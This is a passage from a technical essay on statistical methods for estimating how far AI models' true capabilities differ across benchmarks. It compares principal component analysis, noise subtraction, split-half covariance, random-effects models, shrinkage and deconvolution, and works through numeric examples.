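1. Multiply a candidate X by a factor c. Its squared distance from the data is at most c²E|X|² − 2cE[X·Y] + E|Y|², where the pairing is the best one for X and X·Y multiplies the scores benchmark by benchmark and adds the results.
2. This expression is smallest at c = E[X·Y]/E|X|². For the nearest candidate, c must be 1, so E[X·Y] = E|X|².
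3. Its squared distance is then exactly E|Y|² − E|X|², so it satisfies Kantorovich dominance.
4. Any other qualifying candidate with a larger variance would be even closer to the data, which is impossible.

If the admissible set contains every distribution on a straight line, *principal component analysis* gives the nearest one. It finds the first principal component, the direction in which the points vary most, and projects each point onto it at a right angle. The variance along that direction is the first *eigenvalue* of the table of the benchmarks' variances and covariances. Later eigenvalues are the variances along the remaining directions, each at right angles to the others.

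Calculating the estimate therefore needs no specialized software. But the line doesn't remove all the noise, because some noise moves models along it.

### Subtracting the noise along the line

Suppose we test models on four benchmarks. A single capability determines the true scores, which have a standard deviation of 8 points across models on each benchmark. Every measured score also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 points.

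The true variance along the line is 4 × 8² = 256, because moving along it changes all four scores. The noise adds 4² = 16 in every direction. With unlimited models, the first eigenvalue, which is the maximal-variance estimate, is therefore 256 + 16 = 272, and the other three are 16 each.

Hiew and colleagues estimate the noise from the average squared distance between the observed points and the line, divided by the number of directions off it. Here that is 48/3 = 16. They then subtract it from the variance along the line:

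| Step | Variance | Standard deviation per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal-variance estimate | 272 | 8.25 |
| Noise estimated off the line | 16 | 4.00 |
| Corrected estimate | 256 | 8.00 |

The standard deviation per benchmark is the square root of one quarter of the variance along the line. The noise row needs no division by four, because noise is equally large in every direction.

Without the correction, the estimated standard deviation is 3% too high. With only one benchmark, it would be 12% too high, because the observed variance would be 80 instead of 64. Most of this improvement comes from averaging, which an analyst could do without any denoising method. In this example, projecting onto the line is the same as averaging the four scores, which divides the noise variance by four.

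Hiew and colleagues prove that, if the true scores and noise are both normal, the corrected estimate approaches the truth as the data approach their full population distribution. They also allow for several underlying capabilities, in which case the true points lie in a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set, and the analyst subtracts the noise from the variance in each of its directions.

Maximizing variance determines the line, and subtracting the noise estimate then removes the remaining noise. The corrected figure is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, because it will be too low whenever the noise estimate is too high.

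### Is the variation off the line really noise?

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks in *benchmark correlations*. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that three components explained about 97% of the variance in the scores of 77 open models.

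*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a more recent analysis, covers 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance. The mean rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, close to the 0.80 in the four-benchmark example.

In that example, the correlation falls below 1 only because of noise, and it equals the reliability of each benchmark. Long tests given to a varied group of models should be more reliable. The earlier 198-question example had a reliability of at least 0.91, so two tests like it should correlate at 0.91 or more if they measured the same capability. Correlations nearer 0.8 suggest that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from specialized skill, although some benchmarks are short enough for noise to matter.

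Zhu's prediction test also suggests that some of the variation off the line is not noise. The test predicted scores on one of four "economic" benchmarks, which approximate paid professional work, from scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A single average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, while three factors explained 81%. If everything off the line were noise, the extra factors should help little. The improvement was statistically significant with the linear methods that predicted best, but the single average did better with methods based on decision trees. Part of the gain could still come from better weighting of the benchmarks or from curved relationships between them.

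Zhu's eigenvalues give another check. The first is 9.53, the second is 0.91, and the 11 after the first average about 0.22. *On estimation of the noise variance in high-dimensional probabilistic principal component analysis* (Passemier, Li and Yao, 2013) describes how widely eigenvalues should spread in large datasets when they reflect only equal noise. If the last 11 reflected only equal noise, the largest of them should be about 0.41 with 12 benchmarks and 96 models, less than half the observed 0.91. Specialized skills could explain the excess, as could one benchmark that is much noisier than the rest.

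Zhu nevertheless kept only one factor, using a rule fixed in advance. The rule compares each eigenvalue with those from random data in which the benchmarks are uncorrelated, and the second eigenvalue did not exceed the threshold of 1.57. The rule sensibly guards against reading too much into small factors, but the variation it leaves out isn't necessarily noise.

Sometimes the second component is interpretable. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a first component that explained about half the variance and a second of borderline statistical significance. The second gave positive weight to tasks where a model acts as an agent and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. An analysis that used only the first component would treat this pattern as measurement error.

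Skills specific to one benchmark can make the estimated spread too low, depending on what the estimate is meant to describe. Suppose each benchmark in the four-benchmark example also requires a skill of its own, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance off the line rises from 16 to 25 in each direction, and the variance along it rises to 281. Subtracting 25 from 281 gives 256 again, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 8.0 points on each benchmark. That is correct for the shared capability but too low for accuracy on each benchmark, which now has a true standard deviation of √(64 + 9), or about 8.5 points.

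This can make models seem to converge when they are moving apart. Suppose that a year later the shared standard deviation has fallen from 8 points to 7, while the specialized one has risen from 0 to 5. The corrected estimate falls from 8 to 7, even though the true standard deviation on each benchmark has risen from 8 to 8.6.

There is some evidence that models have specialized in this way. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group had only four models, which is too few to establish a change.

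Question-level results can help distinguish noise from specialized skill. If they imply a noise variance of 16 on each benchmark but the variance off the line is 25, the extra 9 probably reflects specialized skill or errors that question-level results can't detect.

Errors shared by all the benchmarks cause the opposite problem, because they move models along the line. If every benchmark uses the same harness and it suits some models better than others, the method counts that advantage as capability. If this effect has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, Messing's estimate for Terminal-Bench 2.0, and changes a model's score equally on all four benchmarks, the corrected estimate rises from 8.0 to 8.7 points per benchmark. Adding more benchmarks that use the same harness wouldn't reduce this error.

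### Benchmarks with different amounts of noise

The correction assumes that noise is equally large on every benchmark, but benchmarks differ greatly in length. When the noise differs, the first component gives extra weight to the noisiest benchmark because its scores vary most.

Suppose a closely matched group of models has a true standard deviation of 3 points on each of four benchmarks. Three have 198 questions and a noise variance of about 5, while the fourth has 30 questions and a noise variance of about 33. The first component gives the short benchmark 2.4 times as much weight as each long one. The corrected standard deviation is 3.3 points, about 10% too high. In a group with a true standard deviation of 8 points, the same noise differences would hardly matter.

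The remedy is to divide each benchmark's scores by the standard deviation of its noise, run the analysis, and convert the result back into points. If accuracies are similar, multiplying each benchmark's scores by the square root of its number of questions has nearly the same effect.

Published analyses usually divide by the standard deviation of the observed scores instead. This doesn't equalize the noise, and it removes the information needed to estimate spread. Each benchmark then has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues always add up to the number of benchmarks. If all the true differences and all the noise halved, the first component's share would stay the same. Zhu's 79.4% and Krakauer's percentages therefore can't show whether models are converging.

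Eigenvalues can show how much the correction depends on the assumed number of capabilities. For 19 models on five benchmarks, Krakauer reports eigenvalues of 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. With one capability, the estimated noise variance is the average of the last four, 0.13. With two, it is the average of the last three, 0.06, and most of the 0.35 is reclassified as capability. The corrected variance along the first component changes by less than 2%, so the choice matters little for the shared capability in such a varied group, but much more for the specialized skills.

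*Factor analysis* gives each benchmark its own error variance and estimates the variation they share from the covariances between benchmarks. Zhu prefers it because principal components mix shared variation with variation specific to one benchmark. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly argues that methods based on principal components ignore measurement error, so the capabilities they extract fit the chosen benchmarks too closely. Neither method distinguishes noise from real skill in the variation specific to one benchmark.

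### Bias with few models

With few models, the first component partly follows chance patterns in the noise, so its variance tends to be too high. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, calculates the size of this bias for small noise. With n models, p benchmarks and a noise variance of σ², the first eigenvalue is too high by about

σ²(p − 1)/n.

For 20 models in the four-benchmark example, this is 16 × 3/20 = 2.4, which raises the average from 272 to 274.4. The total variance isn't biased, so the variances along the three directions off the line fall by a total of 2.4, which lowers the noise estimate from 16 to 15.2. The corrected variance then averages 259.2 instead of 256, so the standard deviation is only about 0.6% too high.

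Chance variation between groups of models is far larger. By Nadler's formula for normal data, the first eigenvalue has a standard deviation of about 86, nearly a third of its value, so the estimated spread would typically be off by about 16%. This is about the same as with one benchmark and 20 models, because adding benchmarks reduces the measurement noise but doesn't increase the number of models.

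The bias becomes serious when there are many benchmarks and the models are closely matched. With 15 models, 12 benchmarks, a true standard deviation of 3 points and noise of 4 points, the corrected estimate is about 6% too high. If 20 models had identical true scores on four benchmarks with the same noise, the corrected standard deviation would still be roughly 2 points per benchmark because, by chance, scores always vary more in some direction than in others.

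Passemier and colleagues derive a correction for the noise estimate. In simulations with 100 subjects, 20 measurements on each and a true noise variance of 2, the usual estimate averaged 1.93 and the corrected one 2.00. *HePPCAT* (2021), a method for data with unequal noise, showed a similar bias in simulations, where its noise estimates were generally too low and its estimates of the underlying factors' variances too high.

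An analyst who fixes the weights before looking at the scores avoids choosing a direction by chance. If the true spread is the same on every benchmark, the average covariance between pairs of benchmarks estimates the shared variance. This estimate is 64 in the four-benchmark example and averages zero when the models are identical. It doesn't require the benchmarks to be equally noisy, but errors shared between benchmarks still inflate it.

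### When the true scores follow a curve

Because benchmark scores have a ceiling, they may not rise linearly with capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale and treats accuracy as roughly linear in capability over part of the range. For its index based on this approach, Epoch AI plots the expected score on each benchmark as a logistic curve. All expected scores rise with general capability, but those on easy benchmarks level off while those on hard benchmarks are still rising.

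The logistic curve introduced earlier gives these true accuracies for two benchmarks whose difficulties are 0 and 4:

| Ability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 50.0% |

These scores contain no noise, and one ability determines them all, but principal component analysis still gives a variance of 563 along the best-fitting line and 66 off it. The correction would treat the 66 as noise with a standard deviation of 8 points and subtract it from the 563. The estimated standard deviation per benchmark would then be 15.8 points instead of the true 17.7, which is 11% too low.

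If accuracy follows logistic curves, converting accuracies to logits turns each curve into a straight line, even when benchmarks differ in steepness. However, the logit also distorts the noise near 0% and 100%.

For two benchmarks, Hiew and colleagues offer an alternative admissible set made up of *monotone* distributions, in which a model with a higher true score on one benchmark never has a lower true score on the other. The five points in the table meet this condition. The analyst doesn't have to specify the shape of the curve relating the two scores. Because the set is closed, a solution exists whenever the set contains a contraction of the data.

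This freedom also lets noise into the estimate. If the observed scores rank all the models in the same order on both benchmarks, the observed distribution is monotone. The maximal-variance estimate is then the same as the observed distribution, as it was on one benchmark with no restriction. This could easily happen with a few widely spaced models, however noisy their scores. Hiew and colleagues' method for subtracting the remaining noise applies to lines and flat sets with normal true scores, and they give no equivalent for curves.

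### A tiny change that more than doubles the variance

With monotone distributions and full convex order, the estimate can jump after an arbitrarily small change in the data. In Hiew and colleagues' example, a third of the models have a true score of −1 on the first benchmark, a third have 0 and a third have 1, while all have a true score of 0 on the second. Noise moves a model's score almost one unit up or down on the first benchmark and a tiny amount in the opposite direction on the second.

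The tiny movements break the monotone pattern, because a model that gains on one benchmark loses on the other. The best monotone contraction is the true distribution, which has a variance of 0.67. The estimated variance stays at 0.67 as the movements on the second benchmark shrink toward zero. But when they are exactly zero, the observed points lie on a horizontal line, at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. This distribution is monotone, so the estimate includes all the noise and its variance rises to 1.67.

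If one unit is 10 accuracy points, the estimated standard deviation jumps from 8.2 points to 12.9. Rounding the second benchmark's scores to whole points could cause this jump. An analyst using this set should therefore repeat the calculation after changing the scores by tiny amounts.

Kantorovich dominance prevents the jump. Hiew and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if the data approach a limit and the estimates converge, then the limit of the estimates is a solution for the limiting data. They leave open how quickly the estimates converge.

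In this example, though, the stable estimate is wrong. The monotone set allows shifting and rescaling, so the estimate under Kantorovich dominance is the monotone distribution nearest to the data. When the movements on the second benchmark are tiny, that distribution is close to the observed scores and its variance is close to 1.67, whereas convex order gave the correct 0.67 for the same data. Kantorovich dominance, the weaker relation, removes the jump because its estimate keeps nearly all the noise on both sides of it.

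### Algorithms and simulations

For a straight line, the calculation is ordinary principal component analysis. Hiew and colleagues use iterative methods for curves and test them on small simulated datasets with two coordinates.

In their first test, they draw 110 or 1,000 points from a rising curve with normal noise. They then fit a curve using a version of Lloyd's algorithm with an added penalty for departures from self-consistency. In plots, the fitted curve follows the underlying one about as well as older methods do.

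Another test uses points scattered around a parabola and approximates the curve with ten connected points, limiting its total length. The algorithm starts with the ten points along the first principal component and repeats these steps:

1. Find the best pairing between the ten points and the data with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast approximate method for optimal transport.
2. Move the points and change their weights to increase the variance.
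3. Adjust penalties that enforce the length limit and Kantorovich dominance.

Hiew and colleagues computed solutions under both Kantorovich dominance and convex order with 2,000 data points. With 5,000, the convex-order calculation ran out of memory, so they report only the Kantorovich dominance solution. Convex order takes more memory and more computation per step because the program must optimize the whole pairing together with the curve.

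In the remaining two tests, Hiew and colleagues fit curves to 300 noisy points scattered around a step-shaped curve. One test limits the fitted curve's length relative to its standard deviation, and the other penalizes sharp bends. Rescaling the curve affects neither restriction, so a simpler procedure works. It alternates between finding the best pairing for the current curve and the best curve for that pairing, then rescales the result. The researchers used 100 points for each curve under Kantorovich dominance but ten under convex order, because more points took much longer or exhausted the memory. With the penalty on bends, the convex-order curve shrank slightly toward the center, which they suggest could be due to the stricter condition or numerical error.

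These simulations show that the algorithms run and produce plausible curves. Hiew and colleagues plot the fits but don't report how far the estimated variance was from the true one, which an analyst of benchmark spread would need to know. The memory limit should matter less for AI evaluations, since Zhu's complete dataset has 96 configurations, far fewer than 5,000. With so few models, the user can try both relations and see whether the estimate depends on the choice.

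## Estimating the spread by subtracting the noise

If an analyst has measured the noise, the simplest estimate of the true variance is the observed variance minus the noise variance. This estimate removes noise that the maximal-variance estimate may keep, and it doesn't require guessing about tiers. With question-by-question results, the analyst can use the two-way calculation described earlier, then take the square root to get a standard deviation.

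Published test statistics sometimes contain everything this needs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six small open models on the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. Their accuracies were 29.1%, 27.8%, 27.1%, 25.5%, 25.3% and 23.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.92 points. To test whether the models differ at all, the paper reports F, the model mean square divided by the residual mean square. Since reliability equals 1 − 1/F, the same number gives the true spread:

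| Noise removed | F | Reliability | Estimated true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1.92 points |
| Noise that allows for shared questions | 4.45 | 0.78 | 1.69 points |
| Noise as if each model had its own questions | 2.90 | 0.66 | 1.56 points |

Sharing the questions canceled about 35% of the noise here. Wang found that it canceled half on most benchmarks, and the figure is lower here perhaps because these weak models often guess. Even for these six models alone, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.4 points, which is larger than the differences between the rows. Mandujano Reyes chose the models because their accuracies were close, so the result doesn't describe small open models in general.

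### Where subtraction goes wrong

The estimated variance can be negative. Suppose 15 closely matched models have a true standard deviation of 3 points and take a 30-question test whose noise variance is half the binomial value. If the true scores and the noise are normal, the observed variance falls below the noise variance in about a third of runs. *Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes, and Optimal Transport* (Jaffe, Ignatiadis and Sen, 2025) replaces a negative estimate with zero. Zero is a reasonable single best guess, but it is weak evidence that the models are equal. In this example, if the observed variance were 90% of the noise variance, a 95% upper limit on the true standard deviation would still be about 5.7 points.

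Subtracting too much noise is a more common mistake, because the binomial formula is easy to use. If the true standard deviation is 10 points and the reliability is 0.60, the noise variance is 66.7 and the observed variance is 166.7. An analyst who doubles the noise variance by ignoring shared questions gets a standard deviation of 5.8 points. The uncorrected standard deviation of 12.9 points is closer to the true value.

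Subtracting the noise also doesn't correct for a slope below 1. In the earlier example with a slope of 0.85, removing exactly the right amount of noise would lower the standard deviation from 9.0 points to 8.5, further from the true 10. The analyst then has to divide the result by the slope.

### Comparing two halves of a benchmark

An analyst can also estimate the true variance without calculating the noise:

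1. Divide the questions at random into two halves.
2. Score every model on each half.
3. Calculate the covariance of the two sets of scores across models.

If the errors in the two halves are independent of each other and of the true scores, they drop out of the covariance between the halves, which then equals the variance of the true scores. The earlier method for measuring a slope relied on the same fact. In its four-model example, the two halves had a covariance of 166.7, equal to the variance of the true scores, while their own variances were 188.0 and 173.3.

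Some evaluators report the correlation between halves instead. It describes a test half as long, so it understates the reliability of the full one. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

reliability of the full test = 2r / (1 + r),

where r is the correlation between halves. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies it to repeated trials, to check how reproducibly irrelevant context changes a model's accuracy on each question. On Humanity's Last Exam the halves had an average correlation of 0.50, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.67 for the full set of trials. As with KR-20, multiplying a reliability by the observed variance gives the true variance.

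A single random split wastes information, since another split would give a somewhat different estimate. The average covariance over all equal splits is exactly the estimate from the two-way analysis of variance. Splitting therefore has no advantage over subtraction when the table is complete and the questions are independent.

Splitting the scores into halves lets the analyst decide what counts as noise. Keeping all the questions about one passage in the same half prevents their shared errors from entering the covariance between halves. Using a different judge for each half removes any favoritism the judges don't share, which the two-way formula would count as capability. A poor split leaves noise in. For example, if both halves are runs on the same questions, the covariance still includes the noise from sampling those questions.

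*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses both kinds of split on a personality-style questionnaire. Comparing odd and even items gave corrected reliabilities between 0.927 and 0.995, and scores from separate runs correlated at 0.965 or higher. The paper cautions that agreement between runs only measures how stable the same 25 models are. Its items were chosen using half of the runs, which could have inflated the coefficients, so it recalculated them on the other half and found almost no change.

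### Random-effects models

Many leaderboards are too incomplete for a two-way table or a clean split, but a *random-effects model* can still be fitted to them. It treats each result as a sum of contributions from the AI model, the question, the harness and their combinations. Fitting it estimates a separate variance for each kind of contribution, all at the same time. The variance for the AI models is the estimate of the true variance.

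Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted such models to 22 benchmarks of AI agents. Their reliability for ranking the underlying models on one benchmark, with n tasks and a harnesses, is

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × harness)/a + V(residual)/(na)].

Here V(model × harness) is the variance that arises because some models suit some harnesses better than others. Adding tasks doesn't reduce it. When Hardy and colleagues treated each combination of model and harness as the thing being measured, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. For the underlying models it was between 0.148 and 0.841, and unlimited tasks would have raised it by at most 0.097. An analyst who subtracts only the noise from tasks would therefore count a good deal of the variance from harness fit as differences in capability.

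The estimates are on the log-odds (logit) scale, which suits claims about latent ability. Fitting the individual results also avoids the infinite logits that perfect scores would produce. Claims about accuracy require converting the estimates back, and the result depends on where the models fall on the logistic curve.

Sparse data make it hard to separate the effects of models from those of harnesses. In one set of competitive programming tasks, 13 models and two harnesses produced only 14 combinations, so just one model ran in both harnesses, and it is hard to tell a strong model from a favorable harness using that benchmark alone. Hardy and colleagues also fit nine benchmarks jointly, which helps because models and harnesses recur across them. They use a Bayesian version of the method, in which prior assumptions stabilize the variance estimates, and warn that these priors can produce an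 estimate even where the data contain no real comparison. With few models, refitting with a different prior is worthwhile to see how much the spread changes.

Leaving out a source of shared variation can be as harmful as using the binomial formula. When Mandujano Reyes included subject categories but not individual questions, the standard error of the gap between two models was 1.57 points. Adding the questions reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from direct pairing. In an early version of the paper's simulation, the software estimated the variance between groups of questions at zero even though the simulated data contained some, so a zero from a random-effects program is as suspect as a negative result from subtraction.

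*AI Cartography* (2026) applies a similar model to leaderboard submissions and calculates the share of variance due to architecture, benchmark, contributor and deployment choices. Like the shares from principal components, these can't show whether models are converging.

### Why posterior means are too narrow

Bayesian software usually also produces a score for each model, and the variance of those scores is a tempting but wrong estimate of the true variance. The scores are typically posterior means, which are already too close together. Their variance satisfies

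Var(true) = Var(posterior means) + average remaining uncertainty,

where the last term is the average variance of a model's true score given its result.

When both the true scores and the noise are normal, the size of the shortfall is easy to work out. Write τ for the true standard deviation and r for the reliability. The observed standard deviation is τ/√r. A posterior mean keeps a fraction r of the model's observed distance from the average, so the standard deviation of the posterior means is r × τ/√r, or τ√r. Multiplying the two gives

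(τ/√r) × (τ√r) = τ².

The true standard deviation is therefore the geometric mean of the observed and shrunken ones. With τ = 10 and r = 0.60, the observed standard deviation is 12.9, which is too high by a factor of 1.29, and the shrunken one is 7.7, which is too low by the same factor.

Astronomers met this problem long ago. Jaffe and colleagues recount that Arthur Eddington introduced a formula for correcting noisy parallaxes, the small shifts in a star's apparent position that reveal its distance. By 1940 he was complaining that others treated the distribution of the corrected values as an improved estimate of the true distribution. He called this fallacious because the corrected distribution was as much too narrow as the raw one was too wide.

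The same problem affects counts of models above a threshold. Suppose the mean true score in the example is 70 and a regulator wants the share of models above 85. The true share is 6.7%, but the share is 12.3% among the observed scores and only 2.6% among the posterior means. Although each posterior mean is the best guess for its own model under squared error, counting them misses more than half of the models above 85.

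### Restoring the spread while keeping a score for each model

A leaderboard has to publish one score per model, and readers will inevitably look at the whole list. Sen (2026), in *Constrained Denoising, Empirical Bayes and Optimal Transport*, quotes the aim that the statistician Thomas Louis set out in 1984 for such cases: a histogram of the estimates should resemble a histogram of the true values. *Variance-constrained denoising* pursues this by finding the most accurate scores whose mean and variance match those of the true scores. For a single benchmark, the procedure is:

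1. Calculate each model's posterior mean.
2. Estimate the true standard deviation by subtraction.
3. Divide it by the standard deviation of the posterior means.
4. Multiply each posterior mean's distance from the group's average by this ratio.

In the normal example the ratio is 10/7.7, or 1.29. A model with an observed score of 90 in a group averaging 70 has a posterior mean of 82, and stretching moves it to 85.5. The stretched scores have a standard deviation of 10, and 6.7% of them exceed 85.

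Stretching makes the individual scores slightly less accurate. The average squared error is 40 for posterior means, 45 for the stretched scores and 67 for the raw ones. In the normal case, the error of the stretched scores is 2/(1 + √r) times the smallest possible error. This factor is 1.13 at a reliability of 0.60 and approaches 2 as the reliability approaches zero. Jaffe and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, it never exceeds 2 for other distributions either. They also prove that, on a single scale, the stretched scores are at least as accurate on average as any unbiased scores, including raw accuracies.

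The method is useful for publishing a leaderboard, but it doesn't improve the estimate of the spread, which it takes from step 2. It restores only the mean and variance of the true scores, so if those scores aren't normally distributed, the share of models above a threshold can still be wrong. Stretching can also push a strong model's score above 100%.

A stricter version requires the published scores to match the whole estimated distribution of true values. In a marketing experiment that Jaffe and colleagues reanalyzed, the posterior means suggested that a promotional email increased website visits in almost every group of customers, but the estimated distribution of true effects implied that the email reduced visits in a sizable fraction of groups. Matching that distribution recovered two clusters of customers, one of them centered on no effect. Doing the same for AI models requires first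 estimating the shape of the true distribution, which is much harder than estimating its variance.

### Recovering the whole distribution

*Deconvolution* estimates the full distribution of true scores from the observed scores and a known noise distribution. For a test of n questions with binomial noise, the two distributions are linked by

share of models with x right answers = average of C(n, x) pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ,

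where p is a model's true score, C(n, x) counts the ways to choose x questions from n, and the average runs over the models. Deconvolution looks for a distribution of p that reproduces the observed shares.

Lord (1967), in *Estimating True-Score Distributions in Psychological Testing (An Empirical Bayes Estimation Problem)*, studied this problem for tests taken by people and found that it usually has no unique solution. On a test with n questions, the share of people who get each score determines only the first n moments of the true scores p, which are the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ. The test can't distinguish between distributions with the same first n moments, however many people take it. The variance depends only on the first two moments, so any test with at least two questions determines it, given enough test-takers.

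Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, give the example of a very large number of coins, each flipped twice. Suppose a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land one of each. Almost all the coins must then be nearly fair, because biased coins would produce more matching pairs. Two flips per coin are therefore enough to measure how much the coins differ, even though they reveal very little about any one coin.

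Their estimate of the second moment is the average of x(x − 1)/(n(n − 1)). If the earlier scores of 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 come from 20 questions, this average is 0.50. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.49, gives the correct variance of 0.01. This is algebraically the same as subtracting the corrected binomial noise, so at this stage deconvolution and subtraction give the same variance.

Problems arise when we estimate the full shape of the distribution and not only its spread. Lord took the results of 3,135 people on a 15-question test and solved for a true-score distribution that fitted them exactly. The observed distribution was fairly smooth, but chance irregularities in it made the solution swing wildly and include negative frequencies. Lord then grouped neighboring scores and chose the smoothest distribution that fitted the groups. This method assumes that the true distribution is smooth,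 so it doesn't help an analyst who wants to know whether the models form tiers.

Tian and colleagues avoid negative frequencies by placing the true scores on a fine grid between 0 and 1. Their algorithm estimates the first n moments, where n is the number of questions, then uses linear programming to find the shares of models at the grid points whose moments come closest to those estimates. It did well on several real datasets, but its theoretical guarantee requires a very large number of models. One term in the error bound grows like 3ⁿ divided by the square root of the number of models, so with 15 questions it is small only if there are well over 200 trillion models.

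*Nonparametric maximum likelihood* is more practical. From all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, it selects one that makes the observed scores most probable. The analyst doesn't have to choose a number of tiers or a degree of smoothness. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) prove that its error shrinks as fast as any method's can when models far outnumber questions. Benchmarks usually have more questions than models. Ignoring constants, their proof for longer tests would require more than four million models for 30 questions, although they believe the result holds more widely. They also note that when questions far outnumber models, the raw scores already recover the distribution about as well as the number of models allows.

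Adding models also improves the estimate of the variance much more than the estimate of the distribution's shape in the setting that favors deconvolution. If the number of models rises from 10,000 to 100 million, the error in the estimated variance falls by 99%. By Vinayak and colleagues' rate for longer tests, the error in the estimated distribution falls by only 29%.

Binomial deconvolution, like binomial subtraction, treats the models' errors as independent. Both methods therefore remove too much noise when the models answer the same questions, and deconvolution makes the distribution too narrow as a result.

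### The methods compared

The normal example allows a direct comparison. The true standard deviation is 10 points, there are unlimited models, and the methods that need a noise level have the correct one:

| Method | Reliability 0.60 | Reliability 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed scores, or maximal variance with no restriction | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| Posterior means | 7.7 | 9.5 |
| Subtraction, split halves or random effects | 10.0 | 10.0 |
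| Variance-constrained scores | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Maximal variance, at most two values | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| Maximal variance, at most three values | 11.6 | 9.5 |

The two-value estimate is very accurate at a reliability of 0.60, but only by luck. It assumes the true scores take just two values, when they actually follow a smooth curve. Two values always keep 64% of the variance of a normal distribution, which happens to be close to 60%. On the better test, where only 10% of the variance is noise, the same method still discards 36%. Three values keep 81%, which would be right at a reliability of 0.81, so for normal scores, choosing the number of values amounts to guessing the reliability.

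The two methods also happen to give similar estimates for the six MMLU-Pro models. The maximal-variance estimate is 1.72 points with at most two values and 1.82 with at most three, and subtraction gives 1.69. But if the same six accuracies had come from a 150-question test, the noise variance would have been about ten times as large and would have exceeded the observed variance. Subtraction would then have given zero, while the two-value estimate would still have been 1.72.

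Subtraction loses some of its advantage in small groups. With 20 models and a reliability of 0.60, the subtracted estimate has a standard error of about 2.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the observed standard deviation. A single estimate of 10 could easily have been 7 or 13. The observed standard deviation varies less, but it centers on 12.9 because it still includes the noise.

### When the noise level is unknown

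Maximal variance is preferable mainly when an analyst has no credible figure for the noise. If a table gives only final scores, without question counts, repeated runs or a second benchmark, the analyst has no way to estimate the noise and subtract it. The analyst can then report the observed spread, which is also the unrestricted maximal-variance estimate, as an upper bound within the limits described earlier. Restricting the true scores to a few values still requires outside evidence.

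Even a rough idea of the noise is often enough to improve on the observed spread as an estimate. Suppose the observed standard deviation is 12.9 points and the analyst knows only that the noise has a standard deviation between 6 and 11. Subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance gives a true standard deviation between 6.8 and 11.4. The upper figure is tighter than 12.9 and nearly as safe, because it removes only noise that is almost certainly present. Similarly, an analyst who has measured the noise from questions but not from judges or harnesses can subtract the measured part and still have an upper bound.

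Subtracting a guess from the middle of the plausible noise range is riskier. In this example, subtraction gives a worse estimate than the raw scores once the assumed noise variance is about 75% too high, and the binomial formula can overestimate the noise by more than that on shared questions. An analyst who needs an upper bound on the spread should therefore subtract the lowest plausible noise, while one who needs a lower bound, for instance to show that models used to be further apart, should subtract the highest.
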